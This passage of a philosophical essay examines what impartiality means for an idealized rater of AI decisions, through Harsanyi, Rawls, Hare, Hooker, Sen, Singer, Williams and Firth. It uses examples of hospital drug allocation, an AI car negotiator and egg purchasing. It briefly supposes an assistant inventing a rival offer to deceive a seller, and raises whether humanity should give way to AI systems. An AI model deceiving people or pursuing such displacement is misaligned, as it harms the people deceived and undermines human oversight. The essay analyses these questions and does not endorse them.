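If utility is proportional to years of life, plan A wins the treatment case, with an average of 7 years to plan B's 6. But utility in this argument measures how people rank gambles, and people needn't rank gambles by the average number of years they would live. Someone might prefer plan B's six certain years to the gamble in plan A. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the square root as a simple example of a utility function for someone cautious in this way. The average of the square roots is (√10 + √10 + √1) / 3 ≈ 2.4415 for plan A, and √6 ≈ 2.4495 for plan B. On this scale the gamble in plan A is worth as much as 5.96 certain years, so plan B wins. If plan A gave each patient in the first two groups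 one more month of life, plan A would win.

The square root can stand for two things. It may mean that later years add less well-being to a life than earlier ones, in which case the calculation is still ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Or it may mean that every year adds the same amount of well-being, but a gain matters more morally when it goes to someone who has less, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that Harsanyi's theorems allow either reading, but that anyone who is neutral about risks to their own well-being has to be neutral about inequality between people, and anyone who is cautious about those risks has to give priority to the worse off. A developer who specifies how much risk an idealized rater will accept therefore also specifies how the rater divides benefits among patients.

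Harsanyi believed that equal weights followed from very few assumptions. The EA Forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his statement that averaging follows "without any additional ethical postulates" once an impersonal preference is rational. Harsanyi goes from impartiality to ignorance of one's identity, and then from ignorance to equal odds, but Mongin finds neither step compelling. The second step relies on an old and much disputed principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Standard theories of rational belief allow other probabilities.

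In the treatment case, the observer's choice of plan depends on the odds they give to being in each group. An observer who gives probability p to being in the third group values plan A at 10 − 9p years, which falls below 6 when p exceeds 4/9. This is the same threshold as before, because a rater who counts the third group 1.6 times gives it 1.6 of 3.6 shares of the total weight, or 4/9. An observer behind the veil with unequal odds is mathematically indistinguishable from a rater who favors one group. We can rule out unequal odds by insisting that everyone must count equally, but then, as Mongin puts it, the assumption "begs the equal weights" that the argument was meant to produce.

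Mongin finds a second gap. Harsanyi needs all observers to agree about which lives they would rather have, and he hoped that enough psychological knowledge would make them agree. Mongin responds with an altered version of a La Fontaine fable, in which a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, lighthearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Each fully understands the other's life. They can agree on every prediction about how satisfied each man would be and still want different lives, because predicting a preference isn't the same as having it. If observers disagree about which lives they would rather have, the theorem gives each of them a separate formula. So two idealized raters could be fully informed and impartial, use the same equal odds, and still disagree about the plans.

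### Choosing without the odds

Rawls also used ignorance to model impartiality, but he made the ignorance deeper. Behind his veil of ignorance, in what he called the original position, people know general facts about economics and psychology. They don't know their class, talents, religion or idea of a good life, or even how rich their society is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why they need to know so little by comparing them with the parties to John Locke's social contract, who know exactly who they are. Locke assumed that women, and men without enough property, would give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government. Rawls blamed this result on the unfair starting point, since people who know they are strong can use their strength to bargain.

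Rawls describes the people in the original position as free and rational persons who want to further their own interests. Ignorance, rather than benevolence, forces each of them to take everyone's position seriously. He also denies them probabilities, because he thought nothing in their situation supports assuming an equal chance of being anybody. He argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible, since they have no odds to rely on and a great deal to lose. They would first choose equal basic liberties, and then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the least advantaged (the difference principle).

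If we apply the same caution to the treatment case, we compare only the worst-off group under each plan. It gets one year under plan A and six under plan B, so we would choose plan B. Rawls wouldn't necessarily have approved of this use. He was choosing principles for a society's basic institutions, not for a hospital's drug supply, and he didn't try to derive all of morality from the original position.

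The worst-off rule can also justify large losses for small gains. A plan that gave every patient thirteen months would beat plan A because the third group would gain a month, even though two-thirds of the patients would each lose almost nine years. Rawls could fairly reply that his argument for caution applied only where people care little about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum, and nobody is indifferent to nine years of life. But then the veil alone doesn't support the rule, and defending it also requires a view about how much gains above the minimum are worth.

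Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi on the odds and call Rawls's reason for excluding probabilities spurious. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, defends the exclusion on other grounds. He is replying to the philosopher Lara Buchak, who gives the parties equal odds but lets them weigh bad outcomes more heavily. He argues that principles for a society's basic institutions have to rest on moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that those ideals are incompatible with giving the parties the information that equal odds require. If he is right, Harsanyi and Rawls reached different principles because they built different moral ideals into the veil, not because they disagreed about how a rational person gambles. That difference in ideals may be why experiments with the veil don't all push people the same way.

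### Whether full knowledge is enough

Harsanyi and Rawls both get impartiality by taking knowledge away, while the British philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), gets it by adding knowledge. His ideal judge is an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses. Hare claimed that I can't fully know what another person's suffering is like without wanting, as strongly as they do, not to suffer it if I were in their place with their preferences.

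If knowing people's preferences gave an idealized rater matching preferences, a fully informed rater would have the wishes of every patient, each at its original strength, and would have to balance them as if they were all its own. Love for the mother would remain, but as one preference among thousands. A developer could then leave disinterest off the list of traits, because omniscience and omnipercipience would already make the rater impartial.

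Hare's claim allows for a well-informed sadist, who knows precisely how much the victim is suffering, can imagine it vividly, and enjoys it for that reason. The claim is about the sadist's preference about an imaginary case in which the sadist is the victim. The sadist can sincerely want the pain to stop in that case and still want the actual victim's pain to continue. Similarly, an egoist in the first group of patients can understand exactly what it means to have one year left, would want more years in the place of someone in the third group, and still prefers plan A because it provides ten years instead of six.

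Mongin's remark about Harsanyi's observer applies here: "Empathy does not imply benevolence, just interest." Someone who understands another person can use that knowledge for any purpose.

To close this gap, Hare used a second premise, that moral judgments must be universalizable. Anyone who makes one must accept the same judgment about every exactly similar case, whichever role they would occupy in it. A sadist who says that the torture is right must therefore accept being tortured in the victim's place, and the sadist knows how much they would hate that. Hare conceded that the sadist can consistently avoid this by making no moral judgments at all. An idealized rater can't do the same, because the rater's job is to say which decision is right. So the argument has more force against a biased rater than against a sadist, but only because it adds a rule about moral judgment to what the rater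 knows.

Even then, it's doubtful that the rule produces equal concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of it. On the weak reading, people have to believe that their judgment is correct from every perspective, and a sincere racist can believe that. On the strong reading, they would have to keep endorsing the judgment if they really occupied each perspective. This rules out nearly all racist judgments, along with nearly all others. In the treatment case, a self-interested patient in the third group would reject plan A and one in the first group would reject plan B, so neither plan would survive. Hare avoided this deadlock by letting the stronger total preference win, which leads back to something like Harsanyi's averaging. But a rater can know how strong each preference is without being impartial. To be impartial, the rater must also give each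 preference its full strength in the verdict.

A defender of Hare might say that anyone unmoved by all that suffering can't really have understood it. If this is a definition of understanding, then "full knowledge" already includes concern, and Hare has assumed what he wanted to show. It may instead be a psychological claim that people who imagine others' lives vividly enough usually start to care. That is quite plausible for many people, but then their concern comes partly from ordinary human sympathy. And if the rater does come to share the preferences of everyone they understand, they acquire the sadist's along with the victim's. Harsanyi faced the same problem and wanted to exclude sadistic, envious and malicious preferences from the average, which takes a moral judgment about which preferences count.

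Ben-Moshe explains the motive differently. In the University of Illinois' *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality* (2026), an interview about his book, he says that most people want to be worthy of approval, not merely approved of, and that this desire commits them to the authority of Smith's impartial spectator. If Ben-Moshe is right, people accept that authority because of this desire, and more facts wouldn't persuade someone who lacked it.

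### Tossing a coin

The American philosopher John Taurek rejected the assumption that the good of different people can be added up. Suppose a lifeguard can save either one drowning person or five others. Most people would save the five. Taurek argued in 1977 that saving the five gives the one no chance, and that the lifeguard would show everyone equal respect by tossing a coin, so that all six have a 50% chance of rescue. He thought impartiality requires the coin toss.

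A rater who followed Taurek might toss a coin to choose between the two treatment plans. The table shows what each option offers before the coin lands.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years, first group | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected years, second group | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected years, third group | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Average years | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of square roots | 2.4415 | 2.4495 | 2.4455 |

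The coin toss can't come first on either average, because under expected utility theory a gamble between two options is never better than the better of the two. An observer like Harsanyi's would toss a coin only to break a tie. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair chance seems to have some value of its own, which is a reason to doubt the theory's axioms when we apply them to fairness between people. Taurek's proposal is harder to accept when the numbers are large. Few people would toss a coin between one life and a million, and anyone who wouldn't has to admit that numbers count for something.

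So a rater can satisfy anonymity and still choose plan A, favor plan B narrowly or decisively, or toss a coin. The worst-off rule agrees with the rater who wanted plan B for the mother's sake, but that agreement doesn't make the rule's verdict biased. Conversely, when a rater who had been counting the mother's group three times switches to plan A, the switch shows that the rater was averaging years all along and is evidence that the stake has gone, but it isn't evidence that plan A is right.

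### Many people or one large one

Rawls had a deeper objection to averaging, aimed particularly at the impartial spectator. It is rational for one person to accept a painful year of treatment for ten good years later, because the same person gets the benefit. Utilitarians, he argued, extend this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine a spectator who feels everyone's desires, organizes them into a single system and satisfies as much of it as possible. But the patients who lose five years under plan A aren't the patients who gain four, and nobody in the third group gets anything in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and that it mistakes impersonality for impartiality. He wanted to define impartiality from the standpoint of the people in the dispute, not that of a spectator who combines all their desires.

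The objection has some force in the treatment case. If we compare patients one at a time, the largest loss is the five years that each third-group patient gives up under plan A, against four for each of the others under plan B. Plan A comes out ahead only when we add the losses of two groups and compare the total with the third group's. However, refusing ever to add losses leads toward Taurek's coin toss. Harsanyi would also have denied that he ignored individuals, since in his theory the value of a situation depends only on how good it is for each person in it, and never on the separate interests of a state or a culture.

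Ben-Moshe (2021), in *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism*, replies that Rawls's criticism doesn't apply to Smith's spectator, who doesn't maximize anything. Smith wrote that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even if the poor man would gain much more than the rich man would lose, and a spectator who added up satisfactions would have to approve of some such thefts. Smith also said that our regard for a multitude is made up of the particular regards we feel for the individuals in it. On Ben-Moshe's reading, the spectator imagines each person's situation in turn from that person's point of view, then compares their interests without merging them.

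Ben-Moshe uses this to build a rival to the original position. In it, people who have full knowledge and care about one another would adopt the spectator's standpoint, compare their verdicts and agree on principles. They would see their own interests as no more important than anyone else's, so he expects them to choose equal basic liberties. If they departed from equal shares, they would also need to justify this to those who end up with the least. That requirement could lead them to equality, to Rawls's difference principle, or to a looser rule that inequalities must not unreasonably disadvantage the worst off.

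This is a good defense of Smith, but it doesn't help averaging. Harsanyi's observer does combine everyone's utilities into one total, so the objection to doing that still applies. The defense also does little to answer another of Rawls's complaints, that a spectator's sympathy has too little content to yield principles. Rawls pointed out that someone who loves several people equally is at a loss when their claims conflict, because love contains no rule for deciding between them. Ben-Moshe accepts that he hasn't deduced any particular principle, and answers that Rawls later admitted much the same about the original position, where countless considerations can count for or against each conception of justice. In the treatment case, Ben-Moshe's looser rule would have the spectators ask whether one year is an unreasonable share when others get ten. Two spectators could know every fact, imagine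 every patient's life and favor nobody, and still give different answers.

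## Loyalty, special duties and whose interests count

An impartial rater favors nobody, but may have to judge people who favor those close to them. Most people think parents should take special care of their own children, and would find it odd, or worse, for a father to see his daughter as just one child among millions. But a rater with equal concern for everyone might condemn him for giving her special care. If so, an AI system that followed the rater's verdicts would advise people against doing much of what they owe their families.

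### Godwin's fire

The English philosopher William Godwin accepted nearly all of this in 1793, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A building is on fire, and a rescuer can save either a chambermaid or Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of readers. Godwin would save Fénelon for the readers' sake, not because archbishops matter more in themselves. He would do the same if the chambermaid were his wife or mother, because he thought the pronoun "my" had no "magic" to change what is true.

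Few people face such a fire. But the philosopher Peter Singer has argued that anyone in a rich country can prevent deaths abroad by giving money away, so people there nearly always face a choice between helping their family and helping strangers who need it more.

Godwin later retreated somewhat. He listed three errors in *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice*, including "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections", and blamed them on his Calvinist upbringing (Thomas 2019, *William Godwin*). He also added a few chapters on the value of human sympathy to the 1798 edition. But someone can value affection and still think that the rescuer should save Fénelon.

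The British philosopher Bernard Williams seems to have held that a man who even considers sacrificing his wife for the general good has already made a moral mistake. He thought some commitments are so much a part of who a person is that giving them up would leave that person no reason to be moral, or even to go on living.

This complaint is about the husband, and an idealized rater has no such personal tie to anyone in the building. The rater could compare the two lives and still conclude that the husband was right not to. The complaint applies more directly to an AI system that advises the husband, because a system that had learned to weigh his wife against an archbishop might prompt him to do the same.

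Other philosophers, often called partialists, hold that some favoritism is right and that no impartial principle explains why. Some explain it by the projects central to a person's life, and others by the value of the relationship. Simon Keller thinks the reasons come from facts about the loved person, such as what a mother needs, and that the relationship only makes those facts reasons for her child in particular to act.

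### Impartial rules and partial acts

Many defenders of impartiality also reject Godwin's verdict. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes three levels of impartiality: applying moral rules impartially, letting equal concern for everyone decide each action, and choosing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. Godwin wanted equal concern to decide each action. Hooker thinks this is absurd as a guide to everyday life, because it would require a person to give up their heart and both kidneys if that would save three strangers, and to send their employer's money to Oxfam if they could get away with it.

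Applying a rule impartially is less demanding. On Hooker's account, it means being guided only by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant. Someone who rewards workers by contribution, but counts strength above planning because he likes strong people, is applying the rule with bias. Yet a person can impartially apply a rule that favors friends over strangers. Hooker rejects Gert's definition because it excludes any influence from who benefits, and so would not allow this.

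It also matters whose resources are involved. Hooker quotes the philosopher John Cottingham, who argues that a judge who decides a case in her cousin's favor because of their relationship is giving away something she only holds in trust. People in some official roles must therefore count everyone they serve equally, within the limits set by prohibitions on murder, fraud and the like. An AI system that divides a hospital's drug supply is in a similar position. So partialists don't have to defend the rater who chose plan B for the mother's sake, because the drug didn't belong to the rater.

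Suppose instead that a son has bought one course of the drug with his own money. It would give his mother five more years or a stranger six. A rater who applies equal concern directly to his choice will say the stranger should have it. Hooker's view implies that he should give it to his mother, because the two benefits are close in size. But if he could give his mother one more minute or the stranger another decade, choosing his mother would be wrong. Hooker admits there is a large gray area between such cases.

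A rater with no stake in the case can approve of the son's choice. The rule that people may favor their own parents when the benefits are close still permits his choice if the rater trades places with the stranger, so it passes the swap test. Under anonymity, six years for one person is a better outcome than five for the other, whoever they are, but a ranking of outcomes needn't determine what each person ought to do.

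Hooker gives two main reasons why impartially chosen rules might allow favoritism. Personal relationships are a central part of a good life and can't survive without it. Favoritism is also so deep in human nature that every new generation would need great effort to unlearn it. Neither reason applies directly to an AI system, which has no family and might need to learn impartiality only once. Any justification for a system to favor someone has to come from the people it serves.

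Partialists can reply that Hooker reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The reason usually makes no practical difference, but it could. Suppose children did slightly better when trained staff raised them all alike, even after we count everything families would lose. Impartially chosen rules might then forbid parents to favor their own children, but a partialist would still think parents should favor them.

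### An assistant that takes sides

Suppose an AI assistant bargains for its user over a used car. The user would pay up to $9,000, and the seller, a stranger, would accept anything above $7,000. Any price in between makes them $2,000 better off in total, and the price affects only how they share that gain. If the assistant gets the car for $7,200, the user gains $1,800 and the seller gains $200.

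A rater who adds up both parties' gains with equal weight has no reason to praise that price. If the buyer and seller are equally well off, any other price would have been just as good. If the seller is much poorer, a higher price would have been better, so the assistant did harm by negotiating skillfully.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would have the rater judge each AI system by the standards of its own role. They mention ideal observers and coherent extrapolated volition as possible targets for AI systems, but think it far from clear how anyone would put such abstract ideas into practice. Under their proposal, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant promotes its user's interests but avoids harming or endangering others, and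 it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

They argue that much human feedback already works this way. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether the raters want it for themselves.

The two kinds of rater would disagree about several things the assistant might do. The right-hand column applies to a role that forbids lying and requires the assistant to keep its user's secrets.

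| What the assistant does | Rater who weighs both parties equally in each deal | Rater who applies the rules of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains honestly to $7,200 with a seller as rich as the user | Indifferent between this and any other price | Approves |
| Does the same with a much poorer seller | Wants a higher price | Approves, unless the rules protect poorer sellers |
| Invents a rival offer to save the user $500 | Objects only to side effects, such as lost trust | Disapproves |
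| Tells the seller the user's limit, and pays $8,900 | Indifferent, or approves if the seller is poorer | Disapproves |

So the rater who applies the rules is more tolerant of hard bargaining and less tolerant of lying. An assistant that weighed both parties' interests equally in each deal would also be nearly useless as a negotiator, because no user could trust it to keep a secret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI would have an incentive to do so. This practical objection leaves open whether such a system would be better for everyone.

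The rules of a role can be biased. Hooker imagines a man who campaigns for a moral code because it benefits his own group, and then applies it with complete impartiality. Similarly, a company that makes AI shopping assistants could write rules that let the assistants put heavy pressure on the sellers they bargain with, and every assistant could follow those rules perfectly. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to help negotiate the rules. Sellers might accept hard bargaining if they had assistants too, and insist on some protection if they didn't.

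It therefore seems best for the rater to judge each deal by the rules, and to judge the rules themselves with equal concern for buyers and sellers. The developer has to specify whether the rater is judging a deal or the rules, because "be impartial" could describe either approach and the two lead to different verdicts.

Negotiation protects only the people who take part in it. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Counting only their answers would ignore the copyright holders, so the paper suggests giving them a veto.

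### Impartial among whom

Whose interests a rater counts can matter more than the rule for weighing them. Suppose the third group in the treatment case consists of foreigners, and the rater counts only citizens. Plan A gives ten years to everyone who counts, and plan B gives six. Harsanyi's averaging and Rawls's rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible would then both favor plan A. The rater would still be impartial among the citizens.

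The economist Amartya Sen calls this kind of impartiality closed, because it is confined to a fixed group. Open impartiality also gives adequate attention to the viewpoints of people outside the group. Sen counts Rawls's original position as closed, since the people behind the veil know they belong to one society and are choosing principles for it. So the veil does little to expose a prejudice they all share. Rawls suggested a second veil, behind which representatives of different societies would agree on rules for dealing with one another.

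That would protect foreigners' interests to some extent, but Sen also wants judges to hear what outsiders think. A rater could give every foreign patient's years of life full weight and still consult only compatriots about what makes a year worth living. A developer that hires all its raters in one country may have the same problem, even if each rater is fair.

Ben-Moshe describes how someone might get from one kind of impartiality to the other. A slaveholder who is fair only to other slaveholders already accepts that moral judgment should be impartial. He then learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation. His conscience begins to take account of their interests, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them, with their outlook instead of his own. Finally, he sees their interests as equal to his.

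Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton rejected claims that Africans were savages by describing how safely he had lived among them. He also described the terror of captives who had never seen the sea and feared that their captors had bought them to eat. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change, and that not everyone would respond the same way.

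Much of this process is epistemic, so a rater with full knowledge and a vivid imagination should be able to complete much of it. The last step also requires the commitment to impartiality that the slaveholder had from the start. The result still allows for local customs. Smith observed that the politeness people admired in Russia would have seemed rude at the French court, and a universal spectator can accept both standards while condemning slavery everywhere.

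On Ben-Moshe's account, the circle eventually includes all people, and the final step is to see others as "fellow human beings". The account doesn't explain why the circle should stop at humans. People can also learn about animals and try to imagine their lives, although imagining being a hen is harder than imagining being another person.

### Favoring humans

Suppose an AI system buys eggs for a city's school meals. Switching to a better farm would cost each of 10,000 families $20 a year and would spare 5,000 hens from spending that year in a cage. Comparing a hen's gain with a family's loss is very difficult, but let us assume each hen gains ten times as much as each family loses. If we count each family's loss as 1, the total loss is 10,000. If the rater gives hens' interests a weight of w, relative to 1 for humans, the total gain is 5,000 × 10 × w = 50,000w. The rater will support the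 switch if w is more than 1/5.

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer defends a principle on which w is 1. He thinks that discounting an animal's interests merely because it isn't human resembles racism and sexism in important respects, and he wants equal consideration of interests instead. This doesn't mean giving antelopes a vote, which they couldn't use, but it does mean counting their interest in avoiding pain in full. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that his 1975 book *Animal Liberation* drew on Sidgwick's appeal to the point of view of the universe.

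Williams defended favoring humans. According to the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, one of his examples is a burning building, where hearing that a human being is trapped inside is already a reason to help, whoever it is. In the University of Oregon's announcement of his lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, he attributes the opposing view to "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

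*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out and defends Williams's argument that nothing is important from a cosmic point of view and that human beings simply matter more to us. Critics such as Singer want to base concern on a property like sentience, the capacity to feel, but they have to explain why that property matters. If it matters because we care about it, then being human matters for the same reason. If it is supposed to be better in itself, Williams thought, they are assuming that it matters from a cosmic point of view.

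A racist could use the same argument and say that race simply matters to him. Williams replied that racists have usually offered rationalizations, such as claims about intelligence, whereas people who favor humans seldom look for any further reason. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that this is an accident of history, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Williams conceded that favoring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference, so his argument at most puts the two sides on an equal footing.

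Savulescu also thinks that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether they care or not. Williams denied that such reasons exist. A rater could know every non-moral fact and still not know which of them is right.

Williams also attacked the ideal observer directly, arguing that if it took on all the world's suffering, the experience would be an unendurable nightmare, and anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered that the observer would take on the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would be much consolation. The objection has less force against Firth's observer, which perceives all suffering but has no emotions.

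The two sides disagree most sharply about an imaginary invasion. Wise, well-informed and unbiased aliens conclude that the universe would be better off without human beings. Williams thought that humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger one, though he knew how much violence such loyalties have caused. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would reach this conclusion, but he would side with the judge if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. A developer might one day ask an idealized rater whether humanity should give way to wiser and happier AI systems, and the answer could depend on whether Williams or Singer is right.

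Firth's observer couldn't share Williams's loyalty to "our" species, because that loyalty is a particular interest and the observer has none. It could still prefer human beings in general, as an elitist prefers the powerful, but only by treating them as more important in themselves, a view Williams rejected. A developer who wants the rater to favor humans for Williams's reason must therefore relax the requirement of disinterest.

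People can favor humans and still give weight to animals' interests. Williams thought that extending sympathy to animals was itself a human disposition, and Grau, who finds the case against factory farming convincing, declines to say how much being human should count. Someone who shares their view could give hens a weight of a quarter and so support the switch to better eggs.

People disagree about whether AI systems have interests. Some think a system could be conscious, or could have interests of some other kind, while others think these systems only imitate creatures that do. The table shows how the verdicts change depending on whose interests the rater counts. In the last column, 5,000 AI systems replace the hens.

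| Whose interests count | Treatment plans, with foreigners in the third group | Better farm for the hens | Same benefit for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Plan A | No | No |
| All people | Depends on how the rater weighs the worst-off | No | No |
| All people, and others at a lower weight | Same | Yes, if the weight is above 1/5 | Yes, if they have interests and the weight is above 1/5 |
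| Everyone with interests, equally | Same | Yes | Yes, if they have interests |

The justification for loyalty to a mother also bears on this choice. If her own qualities justify it, then it seems a conscious AI system should count for no less than a person with similar capacities. If the relationship justifies it, being a fellow human might matter in the way that being a distant relative does. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued along these lines that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans, and that this reason doesn't extend to other beings with comparable capacities. He left open whether there are other reasons to include them.

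An omniscient rater would know whether an AI system can suffer, if there is a fact about it. The people predicting the rater's verdict don't know, and might use a probability instead. If they would give the systems full weight, a probability above 1 in 5 that the 5,000 systems have interests is enough to justify the expense. With five million systems, the threshold falls to 1 in 5,000. Software is easy to copy, so whoever controls the number of copies could largely control the verdict.

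## What it means to judge without emotion

A rater can have no stake in the treatment case and count every patient equally, but still feel sorry for the third group, who will get one more year under plan A while everyone else gets ten. The rater may be upset enough by this to choose plan B, despite not knowing any of these patients and feeling the same about any other group with one year left. Disinterest and equal concern don't rule out this pity, but Firth's requirement that the observer be dispassionate might, depending on what "dispassionate" means.

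### Four conditions

A strongly dispassionate observer is "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all", a description the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Firth. Such an observer would feel nothing about the patients, the hospital or its own verdict.

Weak dispassion excludes only emotions aimed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. Firth treated interests the same way. A weakly dispassionate rater can feel a general pity for anyone with a year left to live, but not the particular pity that one patient arouses because she used to live next door.

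A third condition is calm. In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that calm passions are real passions that cause little disturbance. His examples include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children. People notice these passions mainly through their effects and easily mistake them for reason, because having one feels much like thinking. Violent passions, such as terror at an immediate threat, are unmistakable. A calm passion can still be strong, since a passion that has become a settled habit can direct someone's whole life without agitating them. In 1959 the American philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal observer who is "in a calm frame of mind", a much less demanding condition than having no emotions.

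A judge may have emotions that don't affect the decision. For example, a judge who is furious with a defendant might pass the same sentence they would have passed if calm.

That judge isn't calm but satisfies the last condition. A calm rater can be quite biased. For example, someone with a quiet, lifelong contempt for gamblers is calm, and is also weakly dispassionate because the contempt is for gamblers in general, but may still judge every gambler too harshly. Hume lists resentment among the calm passions.

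The last condition makes more sense if it lets emotions direct the rater's attention but not add weight to what the rater finds. Suppose pity leads the rater to recheck the third group's figures, and the rater discovers that someone typed 1 instead of 11. The pity has affected the verdict, but only by leading the rater to a fact, and nobody would want to undo that effect.

### The argument from distortion

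The usual case for dispassion has three premises:

1. Emotions change what a judge notices and how much weight the judge gives it.
2. These changes don't correspond to anything that matters morally.
3. A judge is better without an influence that changes verdicts for reasons that don't matter.

It would follow that a judge is better without emotions. But the second premise is more plausible for some emotions than for others.

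The effects of fear are fairly good evidence that emotion can distort judgment. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research showing that people who fear an outcome think it more probable than it is. They also describe outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, which led governments to impose military quarantines. Governments didn't do this for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death but were more familiar.

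An omniscient rater knows every probability, though, so fear can't make the rater misjudge one. Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that won't work, and full knowledge prevents both. But fear can still make the rater give an outcome more weight. A rater who knows that two diseases will each kill a thousand people may care more about the one that kills them all in a week. So fear is a better reason to want dispassion in ordinary raters than in an omniscient one.

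Disgust fits the argument best. If the third group's illness causes sores and a bad smell, a rater who recoils from these patients may value their extra years less, though the patients want those years as much as anyone else would. Disgust can help people avoid infection, but a fully informed rater already knows the risk.

Anger at injustice is different because it responds to something that matters. If the hospital had put patients in the third group because of their race, an angry rater might notice the injustice sooner than a calm one. Some philosophers compare emotions to perceptions for this reason. The harsh punishment of a small child, for example, seems unjust to someone who is indignant at it. The second premise is therefore false when applied to the object of this anger.

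The premise may still be true of the anger's strength. Giubilini and Savulescu note that low blood glucose can make people aggressive, but a rater's blood glucose has nothing to do with what the hospital did. Anger can also give the rater a new aim. Hume observed that resentment makes people want an offender to suffer, even when they would gain nothing from it. An angry rater might choose whichever plan embarrasses the hospital most, even if it is worse for the patients.

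Compassion also responds to something that matters, but its strength depends on many other things. Hume noticed that the same good or evil causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. New things affect people most, and the effect fades with repetition. Uncertainty, obstacles and partly hidden facts make a passion stronger. A rater who reads two hundred patient files in a day will probably feel more for the first patient than for the last, and more for either than for a group described only as "a third of the patients".

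So the strength of an emotion is a poor measure of how much its object matters. That is a reason to correct for emotions, but not necessarily to remove them. People already correct for the fact that distant objects look small. As Campbell explains, Hume proposed a similar correction for sympathy, in which people judge from a general point of view that they can share with others. A rater could let compassion draw attention to the third group and then disregard whatever part of that compassion came from closeness or novelty. This requires only that emotions add no weight, which is a weaker requirement than strong dispassion.

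Firth could reply that a developer who wants to keep the rater's emotions in proportion must first decide how much compassion each kind of suffering deserves. That is a moral question of the kind the rater's verdict was supposed to answer. A complete ban on emotions avoids this problem, which is an advantage in a definition of right and wrong, but it is little advantage if the ban also removes something a judge needs.

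### Whether a judge without emotions would care

Approval may itself be a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* discusses a story about a man whose neighbor treats him badly. People who hear it usually feel negatively toward the neighbor and think that the neighbor acted wrongly. Sentimentalists believe that the two responses are closely connected and that the feeling comes first.

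Strong dispassion could undermine Firth's own theory if the observer's reactions are emotions. Giubilini and Savulescu report that Brandt thought the observer's reaction was something like a feeling of approval. Campbell describes a related theory in which the English philosopher C. D. Broad wrote of a "moral pro-emotion". An observer with no emotions could not react in this way to anything, so on the constitutive reading nothing would be right or wrong.

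Firth can avoid this result if the observer's reaction isn't an emotion. In Brandt's 1959 formula the observer prefers one thing to another, which a person can do without any surge of feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts desires and plans as sentiments along with emotions, so some sentimentalists could accept an observer who had desires and plans but no emotions. Hume would probably have called such a preference a calm passion. He also classed the sense of beauty and deformity in actions as calm, so his kind of moral approval can be quiet too. Part of the disagreement may just be about what to call an emotion.

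The rater still needs some preferences. Hume gives the example of a merchant who adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes and trade. If he didn't care about the result, the arithmetic would give him no reason to do anything. Similarly, a rater who knows how many years of life each plan provides, but doesn't care whether anyone lives, has no reason to prefer either plan.

Several critics thought that Firth's observer would be like this. Richard Henson complained in 1956, in a passage Campbell quotes, that he saw no reason why the observer should approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two similar objections. In 1979 Brandt doubted that "a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all". M. C. Henberg claimed that philosophers who define impartiality by a procedure nearly always mistake it for disinterest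 or impersonality, and end up describing indifference.

Brandt's doubt is too broad, since a disinterested rater can still want people in general to live longer. Henberg's diagnosis seems right about some philosophers. Kurt Baier, for example, described the moral point of view in 1958 as that of an "independent, unbiased, impartial, objective, dispassionate, disinterested observer", as if these traits belonged together. But a judge can be impartial without being indifferent, since a good judge favors neither litigant personally and still wants the one with the better case to win.

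Firth might also appeal to his sixth trait, that the observer is otherwise a normal human being, because normal people would rather others were happy. But much of this goodwill seems to come from sympathy. Someone who was never moved by other people's suffering would resemble a psychopath more than an average person, and it is hard to say how much normal goodwill would remain.

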